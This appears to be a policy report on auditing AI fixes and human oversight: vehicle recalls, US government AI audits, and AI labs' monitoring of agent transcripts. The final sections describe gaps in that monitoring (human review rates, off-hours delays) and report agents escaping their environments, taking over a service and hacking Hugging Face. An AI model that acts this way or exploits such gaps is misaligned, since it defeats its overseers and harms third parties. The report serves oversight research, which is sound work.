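If a fault used to occur once a month, three months without a recurrence are fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen, but poor evidence that the fault has gone. They show, with 95% confidence, only that it now occurs less than once a month. Showing that it occurs less than a tenth as often as before would take about 30 months without a recurrence. For a fault that used to occur once a year, showing that the rate has fallen at all takes three years without a recurrence.

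The 5% is also correct only if the auditor knows the old rate, which auditors usually estimate from a few incidents. Suppose the invented agency had three faults in the three months before the repair and none in the three months after. If the repair changed nothing, each fault was equally likely to fall in either period, so the chance that all three came before the repair is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. Organisations also tend to make repairs after an unusually bad spell, so the following months would probably be quieter even without the repair.

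Months without incidents shouldn't count as evidence if the agency had suspended the model, or if staff stopped looking or recorded recurrences differently. If the model was suspended for two of the three months, the agency has one month of evidence and a 37% chance of seeing no incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open question whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. An agency that reopens the old ticket each time could truthfully report no new incidents, so the auditor should count reopened tickets too.

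For rare faults, rerunning the failure is much faster than waiting to see whether it recurs. Waiting is still useful for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the test.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

NHTSA's follow-up to a Tesla recall shows how much the four claims can differ. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The driver is therefore the human overseer, and the recall was meant to improve that oversight.

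NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the evidence from before the recall. The regulator reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use, and 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the car hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost traction, and in 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. An auditor would call this a deficiency in design, because drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged.

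On 12 December 2023, Tesla promised a fix for 2,031,220 vehicles. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse in some circumstances. But it said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. It held that the driver is responsible for the car at all times, and that the update would further encourage drivers to meet that responsibility.

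NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists the five parts of the fix:

| Part of the fix | What an auditor would want to know |
|---|---|
| An optional setting to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; an accidental steering override then switches off the cruise control too | How many drivers turned it on, since it was off by default in cars already on the road |
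| Stricter attention checks near traffic controls off the highway | What triggers the checks |
| Closer monitoring just after the driver starts Autopilot | Why Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements | How many drivers were suspended |
| Larger warning text, higher on the screen, in two models | Whether drivers notice it sooner |

Installation went quickly because Tesla could send the software over the air. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 90% of the vehicles by its first report in May 2024 and 98.8% by January 2026. These figures don't show how many drivers were using the optional setting. NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change the setting while the car was moving. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of cars with the setting on and off.

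NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* records that on 25 April 2024 the agency closed its investigation of the earlier crashes because Tesla had filed the recall, and opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved loss of grip and five followed an accidental steering override, so all three types of crash were still happening. The notice opening the inquiry, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists no injuries or deaths in these 20 crashes.

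The 20 crashes prove that the update did not end the problem, but they don't show whether it helped. For August 2022 through August 2023, NHTSA had assigned 216 reported crashes to the same three groups, or about 17 a month. At that rate, about 75 would have happened between the recall and the opening of the inquiry. The difference doesn't establish that the update prevented three-quarters of them, because the count of 20 was preliminary and many cars had the update for only part of the period.

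Crash reports are also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives automatic data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported US crashes involve airbags. To compare crash rates, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update.

NHTSA's research centre also ran its own preliminary test of the cars with the cabin camera covered. It found no difference between old and updated cars in when driver warnings began. This is independent evidence that part of the fix didn't work, but it doesn't establish how well the warnings work when the camera can see the driver.

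Tesla also released software updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, both related to NHTSA's concerns, but did not include them in the recall. If crashes later fell, it would be hard to tell which update caused the drop. NHTSA asked for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each of these updates. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the optional setting would prevent, and how it had tested that setting with people.

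The inquiry was apparently still open in October 2025, when CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems under investigation. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion since, so although nearly every car has the fix, there is no public finding that it works.

### Why the school-bus fix came into question

Waymo's school-bus recall raised similar doubts. The company reported that it had validated the new software and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. But NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026, because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after that date. Those incidents show that the harm continued, but their count alone does not show that the fix failed, since the period after it may have been much longer than the period before.

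One later incident had a different cause from the one Waymo had described. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

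Rerunning the original software failure would not have caught this error, because the software's first decision was right. Testers would have had to show the remote assistants buses with and without active signals and count their wrong answers. The invented agency also needs to test its caseworkers. If they have become used to ignoring odd employer entries, they may miss the next fault too, even if the agency repairs the feed.

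In its reply, quoted in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It had linked 12 citations to the original fault in the seven weeks to mid-November 2025. At that rate, it would have received around 30 between April and October, even leaving out the summer holidays, so chance can't explain the lack of citations. Something probably did improve, but the improvement may have come from changes made after November, and citations also depend on how often the police or a school district report the cars.

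### What "closed" means

NHTSA closed two investigations into Tesla, but the closures did not show that the fixes worked. It closed the one that led to the Autopilot recall because Tesla had filed that recall. It closed the other, into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, in April 2026. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the incidents were infrequent and minor and that Tesla had updated the software. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

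The Global Internal Audit Standards, which the Institute of Internal Auditors issued in 2024, require internal auditors to confirm that managers have carried out the auditors' recommendations or the managers' own action plans. The auditors ask about progress, do follow-up work in proportion to the risk and record each item's status. If managers are late, the auditors document the reason, and the head of internal audit considers whether senior management has in effect accepted too much risk. The basic duty is to confirm implementation, so for a low-risk item "closed" may mean only that the fix is in place.

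GAO, the US national audit office, marks a recommendation "closed – implemented" when an agency has done enough to satisfy its intent. It can also mark one "closed – not implemented", for example when circumstances have made it irrelevant, so a count of closed recommendations can overstate how many were implemented. The evidence needed to show that a recommendation was implemented depends on its intent. An agency can satisfy a recommendation to "issue guidance on checking employment records" by producing the document, but showing that it has satisfied one to "ensure that caseworkers detect false employer entries" requires a test.

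Suppose the invented agency reports that it has closed 30 of 40 audit recommendations, or 75%. The auditor reads the files:

| Basis for closing | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Someone independent tested the fix and it worked | 12 |
| Staff installed the fix but nobody tested it | 11 |
| Managers promised to act | 4 |
| Managers decided to accept the risk | 3 |

The agency has validated fixes for 12 of the 40, or 30%. Accepting a risk can be legitimate if someone with the authority to do so signs the decision and gives reasons, but it should have its own label. The four promises should go back to "open".

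A better rule for closing cases would require an independent test for any fault that could stop someone's income, and only a check that the fix is in place for smaller faults. It would also list the events that reopen a case, such as another false employer entry or a change to the feed.

### Does validation slow urgent repairs?

An agency can usually contain the harm from a faulty system first and validate the repair afterwards. If the system keeps running during validation, managers would be right to object that full independent validation takes weeks and that people go on being harmed while the agency tests a repair it could install today.

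In 2026, after problems that included how its cars drove around construction zones, Waymo restricted them from freeways until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In another recall, the cars could drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that all the affected vehicles had received tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still under development. Auditors need to check temporary measures like these too, because sending every car a new limit does not prove that the limit keeps it out of standing water.

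At the invented agency, keeping the model suspended does claimants little harm, because their payments continue unless a caseworker finds a reason to stop them. Suppose an untested repair has a one-in-five chance of failing, and the agency would need 15 working days to notice a failure. If a failed repair led to 150 wrongful suspensions in that time, restarting early would cause 0.2 × 150, or 30, wrongful suspensions on average. Two weeks of validation would instead mean slower reviews and some payments to people who no longer qualify.

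The balance is different when switching the system off is dangerous. A hospital may rely on an AI system to warn nurses that a patient is deteriorating, and might have too few staff to watch every patient without it. If the system has begun to miss some patients, installing a plausible repair after quickly rerunning the known failures could be safer than waiting for an independent test. The hospital could start with one ward, have nurses make extra checks there and keep the old version ready in case the repair makes things worse. It should record the repair as installed but not validated, and set a date for the independent test, which is otherwise easy to postpone once the alarms seem to be working again.

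## What gaps have published audits found between monitoring plans and practice?

Inspectors general, national audit offices and state comptrollers have begun to publish audits of how public bodies supervise AI. Between December 2025 and October 2026, American auditors reported on a health service, the Pentagon, the tax agency, the agriculture department and a city regulator. They mostly compared written requirements with documents, interviews and records, and seldom tested the overseers directly. They found five kinds of gaps: harm that nobody is set up to detect, monitoring duties that staff are unsure about, missing records, systems outside the tracking process, and complaints that don't lead to action.

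### Harm that nobody is set up to detect

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its health service staff two general-purpose AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them use both with patient information. A doctor can paste in clinical details with a prompt, and the tool drafts a visit note or summarises the patient's care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) concluded that VA could not readily detect patterns of error in those drafts.

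The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders. They used Copilot Chat themselves to go through the evidence, and say they checked its output against the originals. They also examined an app in which staff share prompts. Of the 135 prompts there, 79 (59%) were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to upload, so the clinical share of the tools' overall use may differ. VA had no way to measure clinical use.

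The inspectors then searched the system in which VA staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and they found no mention of AI. The chat tools may have caused no trouble, or the reports may have left out their role, because the system had no category for AI and a patient safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient. If an AI summary left out an allergy and a nurse then gave the wrong drug, the manager might record only a "medication error". VA also had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI, so an auditor who traced such an error back to the patient's record could not tell that a chat tool had drafted it.

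To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation. The study found a hallucination (false or fabricated output) rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were rated as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The study covered AI documentation in general, so its rates are a reason to monitor VA's tools but not an estimate of the harm those tools do. The inspectors do not report that a chat tool injured any patient.

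VA was piloting a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. It had classified the scribe as high-impact, so the minimum practices in the federal AI memorandum applied. VA had not classified the chat tools as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts in the app did a similar job. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a chat tool composes new text that can go into a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages.

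The federal memorandum gives the leaders' position some support because it tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader described the aim as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". But the same memorandum requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. Leaving the risk to individual users also limits what the organisation can learn, because without a feedback loop nobody finds out when the same prompt is misleading doctors at other hospitals.

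VA's National Center for Patient Safety might have noticed the problem, but the AI leaders had not coordinated with it when they introduced the tools for clinical use. The centre's AI lead described one meeting with the health service's digital office and further attempts at contact that failed. In 2025 the centre asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes that staff can select. Nobody reached a formal decision, so a forward trace of this warning would end at escalation.

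The VA Office of Inspector General published a preliminary memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 15 January, almost five months before its full report. The memorandum warned that the health service had no "formal mechanism" to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, according to MeriTalk's *VHA’s AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says*. VA then gave the safety centre a seat on an AI subcommittee, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to use it.

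The health service agreed with two of the three final recommendations and agreed in principle with the other, on defining which clinical uses are permissible. It aims to complete all three by April 2027, about 15 months after the first warning. The action plan does not mention restricting clinical use in the meantime.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined the answers of an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chatbot. The auditors found 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or did not recognise what the user typed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

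Managers began to correct the problems after the auditors pointed them out, which suggests that the agency's own monitoring had missed them. TIGTA's recommendations included a process to check that the chatbot's data are accurate and complete.

### Monitoring duties that people are unsure about

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department of Defense in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that seven respondents said the system's outputs would be monitored continuously after deployment, and the other three did not know.

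Someone else in those three organisations may have been responsible for monitoring, but a respondent answering for a particular system should be able to find out who monitors it. The seven positive answers also need checking, because they are statements about what will happen. At the invented benefits agency, an auditor who heard "yes, we monitor it" would ask for the monitor's name, the date of the last review and what the reviewer did about anything unusual.

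The survey found more progress on setting up oversight bodies. Nine of the ten components had established such bodies in their guidance or begun to, so at least two of the three respondents who were unsure about monitoring must have come from these nine. Four respondents said their offices had not identified operational risks for the system, which makes it hard to know what to monitor. Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

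The department's central bodies for responsible AI had also weakened. Its Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and had no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet. GAO linked the pause to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four components said collaboration could have helped them with problems they had during that time. By February 2026, the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work in a 2022 plan were unfinished.

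GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed by email, and both recommendations remain open without a completion date. Carrying them out could help every component, but each component would still have to name someone to establish who monitors the three systems.

### Records that are missing

An organisation may do the work and leave no proof of it. TIGTA examined five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS select cases to work on, and ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) summarises the results:

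| Record | What TIGTA found in the five cases |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Two had none; three had assessments that followed older federal guidance |
| Tests of data quality | One had documentation; four had none |

Program managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the data and considered it fit for use. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers accepted the value of better documentation but had not made it a priority. Without records, an outsider can't verify the staff's account, but the missing records don't prove that staff skipped the tests or that the data were bad.

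The records also mattered because the five AI uses draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. The data might still have been good enough for selecting cases, but someone should have recorded why.

Test records from before a system goes live also help staff detect problems later. Suppose the invented benefits agency had recorded that 1% of the employment records in its old feed were wrong. When caseworkers began to see strange employers, an analyst could have compared the error rate in a sample from the new feed with that figure. Without it, she would have to work out the normal error rate before she could say whether anything had changed.

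The IRS's written AI policy requires responsible officials to set up processes for documenting, tracking and monitoring AI uses, with independent reviews of all high-impact uses. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency introduced its governance policy in February 2026, and that managers were still waiting in July for implementation guidance from the Treasury. The IRS agreed with both of TIGTA's recommendations. It promised to complete the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline, and said it had already acted on the data quality recommendation. A follow-up audit could check that claim by asking for the test records of all five uses.

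TIGTA's finding is about records of testing, so it is little evidence of how well the IRS documents its response when something goes wrong. Auditors would have to read incident files to assess that.

### Systems outside the tracking process

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) listed 82 AI uses in operation in its 2024 inventory. USDA rules require every IT system to have an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts the system's risks, before staff start using it. Authorised systems must then be monitored continually, with their paperwork kept in a central tracking tool. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) compared the inventory with these records.

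Of the 82 AI uses, 73 had started without an authorisation and did not appear in the tracking tool. Two of the other nine lacked required documents there, leaving seven, or about 9% of the total, with both an authorisation and complete paperwork. These are cybersecurity records, so they are only indirect evidence about human oversight. A system's authorisation status doesn't show how carefully people supervise it. But the department had no central assurance that anyone was watching the 73 unauthorised uses, and the inspectors warned that these could have security gaps.

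Even the figure of 82 may be too low. The department compiles its inventory by asking owners of AI uses to report them once a year, and the inspectors could not verify that the list was complete. A tool adopted the day after the September 2025 request could have stayed off the list for a year without anyone breaking the reporting schedule. The inspectors also mention "shadow AI", tools that employees use without the IT department's approval. Employees have little reason to report these tools.

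The inspectors chose eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. They asked for evidence that the department had assessed whether each was high-impact, and found that it had not performed or documented the reviews as required. VA had a related problem with its chat tools. The strictest safeguards apply only to systems that an agency classifies as high-impact, so if it misclassifies a risky system or never classifies it, staff can follow all their other procedures and still run the system without those safeguards.

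USDA had met four of the seven requirements in the inspectors' table. It had appointed a chief AI officer, written a compliance plan, and published a strategy and its annual inventory. It had not updated its other policies for AI, written a policy on generative AI, or put the minimum practices for high-impact systems in place. An auditor who checked only for a named official and a published strategy would have missed all three gaps.

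The department agreed with all four recommendations. It promised a checklist for IT purchases by June 2026, a rule requiring impact assessments by September, and new policies and authorisation procedures by December. The checklist should catch AI that the department buys, but it could miss free AI websites that employees use, or AI features that suppliers add to software the department already has. The department's answer to the last problem is a separate process for reviewing authorised and new systems when somebody adds AI to them. The inspectors' summary of the department's response does not mention the 73 uses already running without authorisation.

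To close the recommendation on the inventory, the department has to supply a copy of the checklist it has developed and implemented. To learn whether the checklist works, someone would have to look for unlisted AI tools, for example in purchase records and network traffic.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, found similar gaps at the IRS. The agency's inventory omitted some of its uses of AI, and staff cuts had left it short of skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. An incomplete inventory also weakens any later audit that samples from it.

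In 2023 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that New York City agencies were using AI without standard rules or an effective governance framework, according to City & State (2023). A 2026 audit criticised the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies could be reporting more fully or using more tools, and the record number doesn't show how many tools are still missing from the report.

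In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The government launched a public register of algorithms later that year. When the court surveyed AI use across central government in 2024, about 5% of the systems it counted were in the register.

### Complaints that don't lead to action

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of each automated tool that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors called that enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased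 risk for employers* (2026).

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists inconsistent intake of complaints, incomplete documentation and few checks that the department started itself. If the department seldom looks for violations, it depends on complaints, and if it handles their intake inconsistently, it will miss some of the few it gets.

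The department probably gets few complaints because applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them. According to the comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. An employer that breaks the law by not disclosing its use of AI therefore also makes a complaint less likely.

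The auditors also repeated some of the department's work. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. The department had found only one. If the auditors were right about all 17, the department had caught about 6% of the known problems. The auditors' view is not a legal ruling, and the department might have successfully disputed some of the 17. But even if half of them were lawful, the department would have missed most of the remaining problems.

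The audit made 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt report that the department committed to adopting most of them. An auditor could check the result by reviewing a new group of companies and again comparing the findings with the department's. The auditor could also test whether complaints reach the right people. At the invented benefits agency, for example, volunteers could phone the general helpline with 20 scripted complaints about wrongful suspensions. If only eight reached the team that watches the model, the agency would know that most such complaints were being lost before anyone could assess them.

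### How far do these reports support general claims?

These audits are good evidence that the gaps exist, even in large organisations with written policies and officials in charge of AI, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. Auditors tend to choose systems that matter or look risky, and GAO warned that it could not tell from its ten cases how widely its findings applied. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

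The samples would be too small for precise estimates even if the auditors had drawn them at random. Three uncertain respondents out of ten would give a 95% interval of about 11 to 60% for the whole department, and the finding that four of five IRS cases lacked test records would give one of about 38 to 96%. USDA's figure has no sampling error, because its inspectors checked all 82 AI uses on the list. If the list is incomplete, the 89% without authorisation is probably an underestimate, because unreported tools are unlikely to have an authorisation.

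The audits also differ in how directly they tested oversight:

| Audited body | What the auditors checked | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| VA | Shared prompts, and mentions of AI in safety reports | How many AI drafts contained serious errors |
| Pentagon | Answers to a survey about ten AI uses | Whether the promised monitoring takes place |
| IRS | Documents for five high-impact AI uses | Whether staff tested the data properly |
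| USDA | Authorisations for 82 AI uses and impact reviews for eight | Whether anyone catches the systems' errors |
| New York City's DCWP | The department's reviews of 32 companies | Whether the tools treated applicants unfairly |

The New York re-examination comes closest to measuring how well overseers perform, because the auditors compared the department's conclusions with their own. Most of the other findings concern whether a procedure or document exists. None of the findings described here gives the time from the first warning to the decision to act, or the number of people harmed in that time. The Australian ombudsman's report on unlawful payment cancellations showed that such figures can be obtained.

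Some of the gaps may be temporary. USDA's inspectors finished their fieldwork in March 2026, just before the federal deadline for the minimum practices on high-impact AI, and published their report in May. The department had missed the deadline, but the inspectors could not yet know whether it would be months or years late. GAO's survey answers were more than a year old when its report came out, although it updated its case summaries to March 2026. But the comptroller's repeated criticism of New York City suggests that such problems can persist after a first audit.

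Nearly all the audited organisations are public bodies in the United States. Government auditors have legal powers to examine them and usually publish their findings, while companies normally keep their internal audit reports private. The lack of similar published findings about private firms therefore doesn't show that their oversight is better. Private firms may have more money for monitoring, but they may also have stronger commercial reasons to keep a faulty system running. The New York audit did look at private employers, but mainly to judge the regulator.

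Inspectors at USDA and the comptroller's staff in New York separately criticised AI inventories that depend on self-reporting, and GAO found an incomplete inventory at the IRS. Because these auditors found similar weaknesses, the auditor of an insurer or a hospital group would be wise to check for them too, but couldn't assume that 89% of the organisation's AI systems lacked approval.

A better estimate would require a random sample from a list that had been checked for missing entries. Suppose GAO randomly drew 60 of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses and asked for each one's last monitoring review, along with the dates of any warning and the action that followed. If 18 had no review, GAO could estimate that 30% of the reported uses lacked one, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 43%. For the other 42, it could also use the dates to measure how quickly people acted on any warnings.

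## How can auditors test oversight when AI systems watch other AI systems?

AI companies now give much of their own programming and research to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents produce far more work than people can read, so AI monitors examine it first. A monitor reads an agent's transcript, which records its actions and usually its written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), and flags it if something looks wrong. People then review a few of the flagged transcripts. An auditor has to test the monitors and the people together, because a problem can go unaddressed if the monitor misses it or if nobody acts on the flag.

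### How much do people see?

Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, and people read at most about one in a million.

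These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Apollo combined them from two of the company's publications, a risk report from August 2026 and a later post on the pace of AI development. An auditor should check in the logs behind both publications that the flags and reviews come from the same weeks and systems.

Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding transcripts went to a person for review. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026), a second-hand account of the company's figures, describes about 1,000 alerts that required human review among tens of millions of transcripts. This matches the inferred range, since 1,000 is 0.01% of 10 million and 0.001% of 100 million. The alerts came over five months, or about 46 a week, and many resulted from staff deliberately testing the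 system.

Oversight can be good even if people read only a tiny share of the transcripts, since the 50 they read might be the ones that most needed review. The share would also fall if a company ran more agents on harmless work, even if it could still catch a dangerous one just as well. An auditor therefore needs to measure what the whole system catches.

OpenAI described its current monitoring in a post on 29 October 2026. According to a summary by Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, inexpensive classifiers first look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, and an AI investigator can go through the agent's full history. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network records before the system alerts a person.

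OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers did not flag. An auditor can use this sample to estimate how much the classifiers miss. If the reviewer found four serious cases in the 5%, the classifiers would have missed about 80 in total. But the estimate includes only problems that the AI reviewer recognises, and the reviewer may miss the same kinds of problems as the classifiers.

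### Measuring the miss rate from end to end

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of a company's agent activity. The miss rate is the share of these flaws that neither the monitors nor the people catch. The method extends the seeded tests that airports and laboratories already use on their staff.

Apollo has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it knows of no published test of the people who review the monitors' flags. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in regulators asking for more, but the companies' own statements also show the gap it describes.

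Suppose the invented benefits agency now uses AI agents to collect employment records. An AI monitor reads their transcripts, an AI filter discards the flags that look unimportant, and an analyst reads the rest. The auditor plants 200 flaws, such as an agent that copies another person's record or edits a file it was told only to read:

| Stage | Flaws that get this far | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
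| Planted | 200 | |
| In work that the monitor covers | 180 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 144 | 36 |
| Passed on by the filter | 72 | 72 |
| Recognised by the analyst | 54 | 18 |

The system as a whole misses 146 of the 200 planted flaws, or 73% (95% interval about 66 to 79%), even though the agency could truthfully claim that its monitor catches 80% of the flaws it examines. A perfect monitor would still leave a miss rate of about 66%, because the filter would still discard half of the flags. If the filter passed everything on and the analyst stayed as accurate, the miss rate would fall to 46%. But she would have twice as many planted cases to read and probably many more false alarms, so the agency might do better to retrain the filter.

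As in the test of caseworkers, the planted flaws must do no damage if everybody misses them. Apollo warns that AI models, like people, behave differently when they think they are being tested, so the results can be distorted if either the models or the people suspect a test.

The auditor can have experts read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to look for problems that nobody thought to plant, but this can't rule out rare problems. If 3,000 unflagged transcripts were all clean, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the rest contained a problem. At a company whose agents produce 50 million transcripts a week, up to 50,000 of them could still contain one.

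If the people at the end of the chain read AI-written summaries, auditors need to test them separately. A summary may leave out the one action that matters, and then even a careful reviewer will approve the case. The auditor could give half of the reviewers the full transcript and the other half the summary, then compare what each group catches.

Apollo suggests a similar test for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run. An auditor would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many the decision-makers reject. In a trial that Apollo cites, AI agents were each secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. To judge the agents' influence, one would also need to know how often people chose those options without an agent's advice.

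### How long does it take to stop an agent?

Apollo's second measure adds up three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to mitigation. One example is an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no such access.

| Delay | Time |
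|---|---|
| From the action to the flag | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the flag to the start of review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of review until staff stopped the run | 2.5 hours |

The total is about 2 hours 48 minutes, and nearly nine-tenths of it came after a person had started the review. OpenAI's wording, as Apollo quotes it, leaves some doubt about whether the 2.5 hours began with the review or with the agent's action. If they began with the agent's action, the total would be 2.5 hours, and the last delay would still be 88% of it.

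Business Today reported only the first two delays, which make the response look almost immediate. The 15 minutes are good evidence that the monitor worked on this occasion. An auditor would want to know what the reviewer and the agent did for the rest of the time. The reviewer may have needed someone else's permission to stop the run, or may have kept it going to learn more.

The auditor could also compare the delay with a rule that OpenAI had published in August. The company expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a page that a severe alert is a false positive. The run in September continued for much longer than that. Staff may still have followed the rule, because the alert may not have counted as severe, or they may have restricted the agent before they shut down the whole run. The paging log and the time of each restriction would show whether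 they followed it.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. An agent working at machine speed can do a lot in a week. Some monitors can block an action immediately, but they generally stop only that action, and the agent can keep looking for another way.

Response time also depends on when an alert arrives. OpenAI has too many false alarms to page people around the clock for all of its monitored work. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour, while most others page people only during working hours and those about internal coding page no one. An alert that arrives at six on Friday evening and isn't read until nine on Monday morning waits 63 hours, so an auditor should report delays for nights and weekends separately.

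Apollo also wants governments to watch for delays that grow during an emergency. In an ordinary week, 50 flags reach Anthropic's reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000, clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks, though the reviewers could probably work faster if they had to. An auditor could find out by sending several hundred test flags in one afternoon and timing the response to the most serious one.

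### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), contain enough dates to reconstruct how the company's oversight performed:

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
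|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance does not reach the leaders who later handle the July incidents |
| 27 June | A security tool reports unusual network activity | Responders trace it to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared service | Staff find that agents had taken control of the service, rebuild it and resume the tests on 7 July |
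| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI has noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence links the agents to the attack | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |

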